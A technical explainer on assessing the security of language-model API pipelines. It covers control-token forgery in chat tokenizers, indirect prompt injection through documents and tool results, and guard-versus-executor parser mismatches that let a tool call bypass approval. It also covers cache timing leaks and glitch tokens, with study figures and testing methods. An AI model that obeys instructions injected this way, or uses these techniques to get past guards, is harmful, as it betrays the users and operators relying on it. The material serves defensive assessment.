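# Security assessment of language model APIs beyond the model: tokenizers, preprocessing, filters and wrappers

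## What lies between an API request and the model?

A language model API is a web service through which a program sends text to a language model and receives text back. A retailer with a chatbot, for instance, rarely runs its own model. Its software sends each question to a provider such as OpenAI or Google, which charges for the amount of text sent and returned. The model itself only takes a list of integers and returns, for every integer in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Other programs do everything else. They establish who sent the request, tidy the text, search it for forbidden content, convert it into integers, convert the model's integers back into text and, in some products, carry out actions requested in the text.

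A security assessment of such a service is an authorised search for ways to make it do what its owner or users would not allow. Much of the work on language models concerns whether a cleverly phrased request makes the model give an answer it should refuse. The surrounding programs fail in other ways, such as when two of them interpret the same bytes differently or one relies on a check that no other program performed.

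### One request, stage by stage

Suppose an employee of the retailer asks the company's assistant about the late-delivery terms in a contract with a freight supplier. The assistant's software finds a page of the contract, which the supplier wrote, in the company's files and puts it into a request with the question. The request is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and contains a list of messages. Each message has content and a role, such as "system" for the operator's standing instructions or "user" for the question. The software sends the request to a gateway, which forwards requests to one or more model providers using its own credentials.

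The table lists, in order, the stages the request passes through from there. Real deployments reorder, merge or repeat them. "Operator" means whoever runs the model's server, which may be a commercial provider or the retailer itself.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The application's request and its gateway key | A request in the provider's format, with the gateway's own key | The gateway's owner |
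| Authentication | The key and the request's headers | An account with its limits and permissions, or a rejection | The operator |
| Normalisation | Text, images and files as the client sent them | The same material in a standard form, for example with equivalent Unicode characters merged | The operator, often the application too |
| Input filter | The messages, before or after normalisation | A decision to allow, block or edit | The operator, the application or an outside vendor |
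| Chat template | Messages, roles and descriptions of available tools | One continuous sequence with structural markers | The model's developer writes it; the operator can replace it |
| Tokenizer | That sequence as text | A list of token ids | The model's developer; the operator chooses its settings |
| Inference engine | Token ids from many users' requests | Probabilities for each next token | The operator |
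| Decoding | Probabilities and sampling settings | Chosen token ids, then text | The operator; the client sets a few parameters |
| Output filter | The generated text, whole or in pieces | A decision to allow, block or edit | The operator or the application |
| Parser | The generated text | An answer, tool calls and other structured parts | The operator, the gateway and the client's library may each run one |
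| Streaming | The structured parts, piece by piece | Network events that the client reassembles | The operator and the gateway send; the client's library reassembles |

The supplier's page travels this whole route as ordinary content. Authentication does not prevent this, because a valid key shows only that the retailer's account sent the request, not who wrote each sentence in it. Encryption also does not cover the whole route. The encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which holds the text in plaintext before opening a second connection to the provider.

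The order of normalisation and filtering matters because if a program rewrites the text after filtering, the model receives text that the filter has not checked.

### From text to tokens

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each represented by an integer id. The tokenizer, a program with a vocabulary file, converts text to ids and back. Most current tokenizers split text into pieces between single letters and whole words in size, and the most common way to choose the pieces is byte-pair encoding, introduced in 1994 as a data compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that translation systems with a fixed vocabulary could handle words absent from their training data. This version starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a body of text, merges the most frequent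 pair into a new symbol, and repeats.

Hugging Face's documentation page *Tokenization algorithms* illustrates the procedure with a toy example. The training text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The vocabulary starts with the seven letters in these words. The most frequent pair is "u" and "g", which occurs 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 times, so "ug" becomes a new entry. The second merge adds "un", which occurs 12 + 4 = 16 times. The most frequent pair is then "h" and "ug", with 15 occurrences, and merging it adds "hug" as the tenth entry. To encode "hugs", the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them and gets "hug" and "s". The word "bug", which is not in the training text, becomes "b" and "ug".

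Two properties of this scheme matter for security. First, the encoder always splits a given text the same way, but different token sequences can decode to the same text. The pieces "h", "ug" and "s" also spell "hugs", although the encoder would never produce that split. Second, many models can represent any input, including odd or invisible characters, because their starting alphabet is the 256 possible byte values. A tokenizer built on letters has no entry for a character outside its training text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 entries in its vocabulary: 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special entry that marks the end of a text.

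That last entry is a control token, a reserved token that marks structure. Chat models have others, such as those for the start of a system message or the end of a tool result. They are necessary because the model doesn't receive JSON or a list of messages. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) describes the input as "one flat sequence of token identifiers", in which a small reserved subset marks where instructions end and data begins. A small program called the chat template produces this sequence. It writes a marker to open the system message, then the operator's instructions, then a closing marker. It does the same for the user's message, here the contract page and the question. It finishes with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the text from there.

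Common software uses one function to convert both the chat template's trusted markers and the untrusted message content to token ids. Before applying any merges, the tokenizer searches the text for control-token strings listed in a table and replaces each with its reserved id. A document that contains one of these strings can therefore create a real message boundary. Yang and colleagues audited 256 deployed chat tokenizers and found that all of them allowed this by default.

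Forged control tokens are one form of a wider problem, prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text that was supplied as data. The supplier could add a line to the contract asking any AI system that reads it for a summary that leaves out the penalty clause. The line needs no control token. It arrives correctly marked as part of the user's message, and the model may still follow it. Indirect prompt injection is the usual term for cases where a document's author plants the instruction and someone else's request includes it. Yang and colleagues argue that a change to the tokenizer can completely prevent forged control tokens, but that an injection in plain language "is unaffected" by that change. Assessors should not record a forged control token as a plain-language injection, or the reverse, since the repairs differ.

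### Through the engine and back

The inference engine is the server software that runs the model. Open-source examples include vLLM and SGLang. The engine processes the whole prompt first, then generates the answer one token at a time. Running one user's request alone would leave expensive hardware idle, so the engine schedules many together. As a result, requests from different tenants (customers or accounts that share a service) are in the same machine's memory at the same time.

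Engines save further work with a prefix cache. While reading a prompt, the model computes intermediate results for each token, and in the usual design these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts open with the same tokens, the engine can therefore store the results for the shared opening from the first request and reuse them for the second. Once an assistant's 2,000 tokens of standing instructions are cached, a 50-token question requires new computation for roughly 50 tokens instead of 2,050. The match must be exact and begin at the first token, so the engine can't reuse anything after the first difference. Reuse shortens the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, so a cache shared by several customers can leak information through timing.

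Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. The engine picks a token, sometimes at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one. It stops when it picks a control token that ends the turn or when it reaches a length limit. With byte-based vocabularies, one visible character can span two tokens, so the software has to hold back incomplete bytes until the rest arrive.

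Streaming creates a similar but worse problem for the output filter. Users like to watch an answer appear as the model writes it. A filter that waits for the complete answer prevents this, while a filter that checks it in pieces releases the beginning before it has checked the end.

The parser comes last, and applications often have several. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which contains the name of a function, such as one that cancels an order, and its arguments as JSON. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traces what happens to those arguments. The provider's API or a local inference server turns the text into a tool-call object. Gateways translate the object between formats and write it out again, and the client's library and the agent framework parse it again. A guard, either a policy program or a person, decides whether the call may run, and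 an executor decodes the arguments once more and runs the call. Different teams often write these programs, in different languages and with different JSON libraries.

### When two programs read the same bytes differently

An interpretation gap occurs when two components derive different content or structure from the same bytes. Web engineers have known about this kind of failure for two decades. A large website usually has a front-end server that collects requests from many visitors and passes them one after another, over a shared connection, to a back-end server. Both servers have to work out where each request ends. HTTP/1.1, an older but still common version of the web's protocol, has two headers for this. One gives the length of the body in bytes. The other indicates that the body comes in chunks, each with its own length, and ends with a chunk of length zero.

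A request can carry both a Content-Length header, which gives a byte count, and a Transfer-Encoding header, which marks the body as chunked, and the two can conflict. The standard tells servers to ignore the byte count in that case. *HTTP request smuggling*, from PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing web applications, explains that this rule may be enough for a single server and still fail for a chain of servers. If the front end does not support chunks in requests and uses the byte count, while the back end follows the rule, they place the end of the request at different points. The leftover bytes stay on the connection, and the back end treats them as the start of the next visitor's request. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the protocol, describes the technique in *RFC 9112* as exploiting differences in parsing to hide requests that a policy might otherwise block.

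In the web case, one party is at fault, because a server that cannot read chunked bodies departs from the standard. JSON parsers can disagree even when they all follow the specification, which recommends that the names in an object be unique but doesn't define the result when a name appears twice. JavaScript keeps the last copy and some other parsers keep the first, so a guard and an executor that use different parsers can read the same request differently. An airline test by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz exploited a related disagreement about upper and lower case in names. Every program behaved as documented, yet the guard approved the cancellation of the user's own reservation, the executor cancelled another customer's, and the audit log recorded the approved cancellation.

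MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has entries for both situations. *CWE-435* covers components that behave correctly on their own but incorrectly when connected. Its example dates from 1998, when Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that operating systems handled unusual network packets so differently that an intrusion detector could not know how the computer behind it would interpret them. When products depart from a specification, MITRE uses the narrower term *Interpretation Conflict*, in which one product handles inputs differently from another and acts incorrectly based on its picture of the other's state. MITRE acknowledges that the distinction between the two is less clear when a practice spreads without any standard. Chat templates seem to meet that description, since each model family has its own.

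Most interpretation gaps are harmless. According to Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, an attack can work only if the disputed field affects the guard's decision, the two programs resolve it differently, and the bytes reach both unchanged. A disagreement about a comment field, for example, does not change the guard's decision. An assessor who reports every parser difference as a vulnerability will make the few harmful ones hard to find.

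Still, the web's experience gives little reason to expect careful patching to remove the dangerous disagreements. Kettle (2025), in *HTTP/1.1 Must Die*, reports that six years of repairs had mostly made the problem harder to detect. Firewalls blocked the well-known test requests, so scans came back clean while the underlying disagreement remained. One flaw inside the infrastructure of the network company Cloudflare exposed more than 24 million websites to takeover before the company patched it, within hours of the report. Kettle works for PortSwigger and campaigns for the protocol's retirement, which may affect his rhetoric, but the cases come from authorised tests of live systems. He recommends using HTTP/2 all the way to the back end, because it has a single built-in way to state a request's length. A front end that translates HTTP/2 requests to HTTP/1.1 for the next server loses most of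 the benefit.

The analogy to web servers is limited. A web server's parser follows written rules, so an engineer can in principle make two servers parse the same JSON identically. No one wrote the rules by which a model interprets a paragraph, so a filter and a model can agree more or less often, but not exactly.

A chain can also fail when all its components interpret the input the same way. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for a component that accepts an earlier component's output without an independent check. In the retailer's assistant, one program might extract text from a scanned contract, and the next might treat that text as if an employee had typed it. Stored material has the same weakness because it can re-enter processing later without being checked again. The concept is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. Schwarz, a sole independent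 author, tested four models in text-only sessions and acknowledges having no view of the providers' internal workings.

### Four attackers

Whether a gap is exploitable depends on who can put bytes where.

An API client holds a valid key and controls everything in its own requests: the messages and their roles, the tool descriptions, the images, the sampling settings and the timing. If an interface accepts token ids directly, the client can choose those too and bypass the tokenizer. The client can also repeat a request thousands of times and compare the results. It does not control the server's template or filters, or other customers' requests.

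Someone who only writes a document that the model reads has much less access. The freight supplier has no key, sends no request and normally never sees the model's answer. It chooses some text, which must survive extraction from the file, selection by the search system and, if the aim is a tool call, rewriting by the model. How much survives has to be measured. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tried to get repeated or disguised names into tool calls through content alone. They did not observe any of the ten models writing such a name into the call itself, though the models did copy such names into text inside an argument. Someone who publishes a tool is in a stronger position than someone who writes a document, because the model reads the tool's description and the guard's software also uses the tool's schema, the formal list of permitted arguments.

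Another tenant is an ordinary customer of the same service whose requests share hardware, batches or caches with the victim's. This attacker chooses what prompts to send and when, and observes the answers, errors and delays that result. It has no access to the victim's text, so any attack has to work through what the two accounts share.

An intermediary, such as a gateway's owner or someone who has broken into the gateway, can read and rewrite traffic in both directions and holds the credentials. It can substitute a cheaper model or alter a tool call after the model has written it. The attacker needed this position for the airline cancellation above, in which a compromised gateway rewrote the bytes. A finding from one position is weak evidence about another, so the paper reports results separately for each. One party may hold two positions. For example, the publisher of a malicious tool may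 also be able to write a note that the model reads.

### What an assessor can inspect

The same assessment looks quite different depending on how the assessor reaches the model.

| | Closed provider API | Self-hosted open-weight model | Access through a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request that reaches the model's server | Known, since the assessor sends it | In the server's logs | Known only to the gateway's owner and the provider |
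| Chat template and token ids | Mostly hidden; token counts give hints | Files on disk; the assessor can print every id | Mostly hidden, and the gateway may add text |
| Filters | Effects only: a block, an error, an edited answer | Open to separate tests, if the operator has installed any | Effects only, with two possible owners |
| Engine and prefix cache | Timings and usage figures | Settings, logs and memory | Timings that include the gateway's own delay |
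| Model output before parsing | Partly visible; some APIs return tool arguments as raw text | Visible | Whatever the gateway wrote out anew |

When a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, an attacker can read the same template and tokenizer files as the assessor. Yang and colleagues assume this throughout their analysis and do not count secrecy as a defence. The operator is also responsible for every stage, including filters that a commercial provider might have supplied.

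Testers can infer how a closed service handles requests even when they cannot inspect it. Kettle detects hidden disagreements between web servers by sending nearly identical requests and comparing the responses. If a partly disguised header produces a response that neither the normal header nor its absence can produce, that is strong evidence that two servers behind the address read the header differently. The same reasoning applies to language model services, but random variation in their answers makes each comparison noisier, so comparisons need to be repeated.

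When a request passes through a gateway, an odd result can come from either the gateway or the provider. An assessor with a separate account at the provider can help find out which by sending the same request both through the gateway and directly, if both routes reach the same model version with the same settings. Kettle remarked that adopting a cloud proxy imports another company's technical debt, and this applies well to gateways.

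### Why the model's answers are not enough

Sending a chatbot hostile requests and reading the replies is a natural and worthwhile test, but a refusal does not show which component refused. It could have been the input filter, the model or the output filter, and the other two may not work. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes an application in which a model writes database queries and a separate check screens them. If the model declines to write a destructive query, the check may add little, and the test does not exercise it. A routine model upgrade could remove that refusal, and the paper warns against counting it as a guarantee because it depends on the model, provider, context and form of attack.

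Some security failures happen before the model answers. *AI security testing*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, says that a document search component has failed if it returns a passage the user has no right to read, even if the model then declines to use it. OWASP therefore recommends querying the search index directly with different users' credentials. For tools, it recommends sending crafted calls straight to the access-control layer, without the model, because prompt injection can bypass a rule that exists only in the system message.

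Other failures leave the answer unchanged. A timing leak from a shared cache alters only the delay. If the guard and the executor parse a tool call differently, the user can still receive a normal confirmation and the log can show no problem. Testing either parser alone doesn't reveal the mismatch, so a tester has to give both programs identical bytes and compare the results. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz did this with 17 configurations of parsers and validators, and most pairs produced different results on at least some inputs.

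Testing the model in isolation leaves out protections that customers' requests pass through. OWASP advises testers to send their attacks to the system's API instead, with the production versions, permissions and settings. An assessor needs this end-to-end test to learn what an attacker could achieve today. The assessor also needs to test each component separately to learn which protection blocked an attack and whether another backs it up.

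## What can go wrong when text is turned into tokens?

The tokenizer's most serious security failure is control-token forgery. Suppose the freight supplier types into its contract the characters that end a user's turn in the model's chat format, followed by the characters that open a system message. With default settings, the model then receives a conversation with a second system message, written by the supplier. The failure appears as a wrong integer in the tokenizer's output, so an assessor can look for it without running the model.

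### The condition for safety

The fault arises because the same function encodes both message content and the template's markers. Markers are the written forms of control tokens, and the function turns them into reserved ids. Yang and colleagues' condition for safety is that no text an attacker can choose may produce a reserved id that the template uses. They write this as E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every such text t, where E(t) is the set of ids the encoder produces from t and C is the set of reserved ids the template uses. Ordinary software fails this condition even for the simplest t, a correctly spelled marker. The condition does not cover token ids that a client submits directly.

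Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of this problem to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of it. Willison gave an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, the model's tokenizer in Hugging Face's software turned the marker for the assistant's turn into the single id 32001. With the option split_special_tokens turned on, the same characters became six ordinary ids. Willison hoped that Hugging Face's function for filling in chat templates would avoid the problem, and asked for confirmation. Two years later, Yang and colleagues found in their audit that 99.6% of the tokenizers converted markers in message content through that function too.

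Other libraries handle markers differently. By default, OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error when a text contains a marker, according to a copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork. Code in PyTorch's documentation treats every marker in a text as ordinary characters and adds the real start and end tokens by id. Switching libraries may therefore change, without any warning, whether a marker gets a request rejected, is read as harmless text or forges a boundary. *Control Tokens*, a documentation page from the French model developer Mistral, lists robustness against prompt injection among the benefits of such tokens, but that benefit depends on preventing attackers from supplying the ids.

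### What the usual option leaves open

Yang and colleagues tested 256 of the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, keeping those that had a chat template and at least one non-trivial control token, and that loaded without running code from the repository. To find each model's control tokens, they rendered trial conversations and recorded the reserved ids that appeared. They then put each control token's text into a user message on its own, inside a sentence, repeated, and in several Unicode forms. By default, every tokenizer produced a reserved id from at least one of these strings, and 56.6% still did with split_special_tokens on.

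The option fails because it applies only to tokens that the model's configuration labels as special, and 56.2% of the models have at least one control token without that label. The markers that most often get through are those that open and close tool calls, tool results and passages of the model's reasoning. Developers may leave these markers unlabelled to keep them in the model's output. According to Hugging Face's documentation, software can skip special tokens when it converts the output back to text, and a parser that searches this text for tool calls needs the markers. In an agent, a model that acts through tools, the same markers enclose material that outsiders write.

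Exposure varies widely by developer. With the option on, 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers remained forgeable, compared with none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a separate census of 400 popular chat models and grouped those whose tokenizers behave identically, which left 67 configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option did not stop an attacker from producing at least one tool or reasoning token. The share of configurations affected, about half, is the better guide to how developers set up tokenizers. Assessors are likely to meet the problem at a rate closer to the 64% of models affected, because a few families with many variants dominate the downloads.

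Slightly altered markers can also work. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variants by changing case, inserting spaces or invisible characters, and applying different Unicode forms. With default settings, 27.3% of the variants put a reserved id into the sequence. Turning the option on reduced this to 5.1%, though the rate was still 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. Filters that list the known markers blocked every variant in this set, but that doesn't guarantee they would block others.

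### How much a reserved id helps an attacker

A forged marker could influence the model through its reserved id or because the text looks like a boundary. Zhan and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing different token sequences that decode to identical bytes. In their experiment, the attacker controls one tool result, where the forged text closes the tool's turn, opens a system message with the attacker's instruction and reopens the user's turn. The cases come from the InjecAgent benchmark, where an attack succeeds if the model's next step calls the tool that the attacker named.

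In the Reserved condition, the markers keep their reserved ids. In Split, the encoder turns the same characters into ordinary tokens. This adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour by itself. To control for this, a third condition, Matched, keeps the reserved ids but breaks ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into smaller pieces until the prompt has the same number of tokens as in Split. The identity gap is the attack's success rate in Matched minus its rate in Split, and it measures how much the reserved ids add to the attack's success. A fourth condition, Plaintext, uses plain role labels instead of markers.

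The table gives success rates in per cent, over 400 cases per row.

| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
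| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since Matched stayed within 1.7 points of Reserved. Removing the reserved ids lowered success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four families. On Llama-3.1-8B, a split marker did worse than plain labels. Zhan and colleagues ran each configuration three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was significant in every run. This precaution was sensible because up to 23.7% of individual outcomes changed between identical runs.

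The effect seems to come from the vector of learned numbers that the model looks up for each id. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhan and colleagues kept the token sequence the same and replaced only the vectors at the markers. The success rate was 58.4% when they used the average of the vectors for a marker's ordinary pieces, and 96.1% when they used the vector of an unrelated control token. They also found that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, strengthened the preference for reserved markers in all three models they compared before and after it. They attribute this to reserved markers appearing only at genuine boundaries during this training, so that the vector comes to signal that a new instruction follows.

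Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of 8.1 points for direct harm and one indistinguishable from zero for data stealing. Success on this model depends mostly on the marker's text, and capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered it by 39 points. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. With reasoning switched off, the gap for direct harm grew to 49.8 points, mainly because success in Split fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. Without reserved ids, the model apparently has to infer from the text that a new turn has begun.

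An earlier null result also came from Qwen3-8B. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) split the markers into single characters, and the probability of the target tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack relies on text shaped like tags, not on particular control tokens. When Zhan and colleagues applied the same split to their own cases, the share of episodes in which the attack succeeded fell by 54 points. They then forced the model to begin a tool call and measured the probability of the attacker's tool. The split lowered this probability by 0.14 points on Qwen3-8B and 39.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

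A probability that starts near 100% has little room to show a change, and forcing a tool call hides the episodes in which the model would have called no tool. The reconstruction may not be exact, because Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of the token that opens a tool call, and they used different forged text. Even so, one saturated measure on one model cannot support a general claim that reserved ids do not matter.

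The gap also appears on AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs longer, multi-step tasks and checks whether the attack achieves its goal. There it was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Zhan and colleagues also forged text using only the tool markers that split_special_tokens does not split. On the InjecAgent cases, the gap for this attack was between 9.4 and 19.9 points on every model with such tokens, though the attack was weaker overall than the forged system message.

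### Why a second study found only 7 points

Yang and colleagues got a much smaller estimate of the same quantity. They appended an injected instruction to the input for three routine tasks, such as sentiment classification, and counted a success when the model printed a given string. In the versions with markers, forged text closed the user's turn, added a short assistant reply and opened a new user turn. Across five models, the instruction succeeded on average 62.4% of the time with no markers, 92.8% with markers encoded as ordinary text and 99.9% with reserved ids. Markers encoded as ordinary text therefore raised the success rate by 30.4 percentage points, and using reserved ids raised it by only another 7.1.

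Ministral-3-8B, with a difference of 32.8 points, accounts for more than nine tenths of that average. On each of the other four models, the attack already succeeded at least 98% of the time without reserved ids, so using them could add at most 2 points.

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, but Yang and colleagues measured a difference of 0.3 points, while Zhan and colleagues measured 58.2. The form of the forged text does not explain this gap, because Zhan and colleagues still measured 54.6 points on this model when they forged an assistant reply followed by a new user turn. The difficulty of the attack is a more likely reason. Yang and colleagues placed a request for a harmless string in a user message, where instructions normally appear, and marker-like text was enough. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, an instruction inside a tool result had to produce a call to a particular tool.

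A second test by Yang and colleagues supports this reading. They added one sentence to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore instructions in it. The plain injection's success rate then fell to 4.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.0% on Ministral-3-8B, but the forged turn still succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. Without reserved ids, the forged turn's success rate dropped to 50.0% and 23.3%. The ids therefore added 48.3 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, close to the figures from Zhan and colleagues. The added sentence stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B but none on GPT-OSS-20B.

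The two studies are therefore more compatible than they appear from their headline numbers. A reserved token id helps an attacker most when the injection would otherwise have been stopped, so a test with an undefended prompt will understate that benefit.

### What each repair protects and damages

The older repairs change the message before tokenization. Stripping deletes any marker, masking replaces it with a placeholder, and escaping replaces its characters with similar-looking ones. The split_special_tokens option instead changes how the tokenizer processes the unmodified message, with the omissions described above.

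Yang and colleagues propose nameless tokenization, which keeps the control tokens in the vocabulary but stops the tokenizer from converting text into their ids. The software copies the tokenizer, empties the copy's table of control-token strings and uses the copy for all message content. It then fills in the chat template with placeholders for the messages, finds the template's own markers and writes their ids directly. The model does not change. None of the 16,415 altered markers produced a reserved id.

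The next table compares the repairs under the plain task instruction, with all figures in per cent. The first three columns give attack success (lower is better), and the last gives accuracy on questions about text that contains markers (higher is better).

| Repair | Forged user turn | Forged system turn | Forged tool result | Text with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 46.9 | 33.1 | 8.5 |
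| Strip | 74.6 | 64.5 | 34.0 | 2.2 |
| Mask | 77.8 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 23.0 |
| Escape | 94.7 | 59.7 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 92.8 | 68.0 | 7.4 | 59.9 |

Yang and colleagues did not include split_special_tokens in this comparison. It should protect about as well as nameless tokenization on a tokenizer where it covers every control token, such as Llama-3.1's. The tool-result column covers only the two models whose templates have a tool role, and nearly all of the improvement from 33.1% to 7.4% comes from one of them, Qwen-3.8-27B.

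Every repair made the forged system turn more successful on average, and nameless tokenization raised its success rate most, from 46.9% to 68.0%. With reserved ids, the forged text ends the user's turn and puts the instruction into a separate system message. Without them, the forged text stays inside the user's turn, where some models are more likely to act on it. The rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen-3.8-27B. Yang and colleagues give no figures for this attack with the defensive sentence in place, so it is unclear whether the increase would persist in a better-defended prompt.

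Adding nameless tokenization to a training-based defence can make some attacks more successful, so an operator who combines defences needs to test the combination. Instructional segment embedding trains a model with an added signal for which parts of its input are instructions. In a test on one such model, the forged system turn succeeded 20.6% of the time. Adding nameless tokenization raised this to 63.2%, although it cut the success rate of the forged user turn from 26.0% to 2.0%. ASIDE, another training-based defence, represents instructions and data differently inside the model. It kept the success rate of every tested attack below 1% but lowered accuracy on clean tasks by 11.4 points.

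Damage to legitimate text is easier to judge. On ordinary tasks, all the repairs scored about the same as no repair. Scores differ when a message quotes markers, as a log file or programming tutorial might. Yang and colleagues built 200 such items and asked models to copy the text, name the first marker, count the markers or redact them. The default tokenizer does badly here because copying a marker requires the model to produce an id that ends its own turn. Stripping the markers removes the text the question is about. But the 200 items are synthetic and do not show how often real users send such text.

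Rejecting the request, which is tiktoken's default, also has a drawback. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Sourcegraph, krzysztop described how the tool rejected a repository of teaching material about language models because the files contained markers. If software handles the error badly, anyone who can add a document to a collection can make other people's requests fail.

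Zhan and colleagues built an encoder on a principle similar to nameless tokenization, and it changed no token in 562 benign tool outputs. They note that emptying the table of control tokens is not enough for Kimi-K2, because five tool-related ids belong to its base vocabulary and the encoder has to exclude them explicitly. They also note that the protection is lost if a later program joins the prompt into one string and tokenizes it again. When an attacker searched for other spellings, the encoder lowered the best success rate by only 1.6 to 12.2 points. This evidence supports adopting such an encoder for its guarantee about ids and because it leaves the text intact, but not as a general defense against prompt injection.

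### Testing for forgery

An assessor who can run the tokenizer should first render sample conversations that include tool calls, tool results and reasoning, then list the reserved ids that appear. Listing only the configuration's special tokens would miss reserved ids that aren't labelled as special. The assessor then puts the marker for each id in every field that an outsider can influence and sends the request through the production code. Tool results need a separate test. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that vLLM 0.11.0 converted six chat and tool markers to reserved ids in both tool results and user messages.

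A system fails the test if any reserved token id appears within the untrusted text. The template's own markers also produce reserved ids, so the assessor should compare the sequence with one from the same prompt in which a harmless word replaces the marker in the untrusted text. The test involves no sampling, so one run is enough for a given string and software version.

Testers should also check that a repair hasn't damaged the tokenizer. The ids should decode to the original bytes, and ordinary prompts should produce the same ids as before the repair. The test text should include leading spaces, accented letters and emoji. Zhan and colleagues describe a shortcut, calling the tokenizer's merging step directly, that drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji. It works correctly on plain markers, which a tester would probably try first.

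An assessor who doesn't have the tokenizer can use the input token count that the API reports instead. Capitalising a marker's first letter stops it from matching the reserved id. In the families that Zhan and colleagues tested, the capitalised marker has as many tokens as the real marker has when it is split. The assessor can send one message with ten real markers, separated by a common word, and another with ten capitalised ones, and compare the counts. For a marker that splits into six tokens, as Qwen3's start-of-turn marker does, the counts work out as follows.

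| What the service does with a marker | Tokens from ten real markers | Tokens from ten capitalised markers |
|---|---|---|
| Converts it to a reserved id | About 10 | About 60 |
| Reads it as ordinary text | About 60 | About 60 |
| Deletes it | About 0 | About 60 |
| Rejects it | Error | About 60 |

This test is extrapolated from findings on self-hosted models, since Zhan and colleagues did not study hosted APIs. The tester needs the marker's exact spelling, which closed providers may not publish. A gateway may also report a token count from its own tokenizer.

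A tester can also put a canary instruction, a harmless request for a unique string, behind a forged marker and see whether the model obeys it, but this is weaker evidence. If the model obeys, it is open to injection, but the tokenizer isn't necessarily at fault. In the undefended tests by Yang and colleagues, misspelled markers that produced no reserved id still succeeded 93.0% of the time. Asking the model to copy a marker back is also unreliable, because models failed 26% of these requests even with nameless tokenization.

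### Tokens that the model barely learned

Some ordinary vocabulary entries cause trouble because they are under-trained. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), such tokens occur too rarely in the training text to receive enough updates, and developers seldom identify them. The best-known example is the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which triggered erratic behaviour in GPT models. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a code model, to variable names and their parts.

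A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model's output inconsistent with its input. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits Li and colleagues (2024) with the first comprehensive study, which covered seven models and 182,517 tokens. In *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues asked models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one task on 17.17% of entries, and Qwen3.8-27B did on 11.86%. Failing any one task is a broad definition of a glitch token, since counting characters is hard for a model that reads whole tokens.

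One example from Tang and colleagues is the string "fortawesome". A model given this string described a game about building forts, but when a space was added after "fort", it correctly described an icon library. In a larger system, a database and an approval screen could show the right name while the model acts on a different meaning. The evidence concerns reliability more than attacks, although Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that links glitch tokens to unsafe output. A reasonable test is to have the model repeat the product names, account codes and commands that the application depends on.

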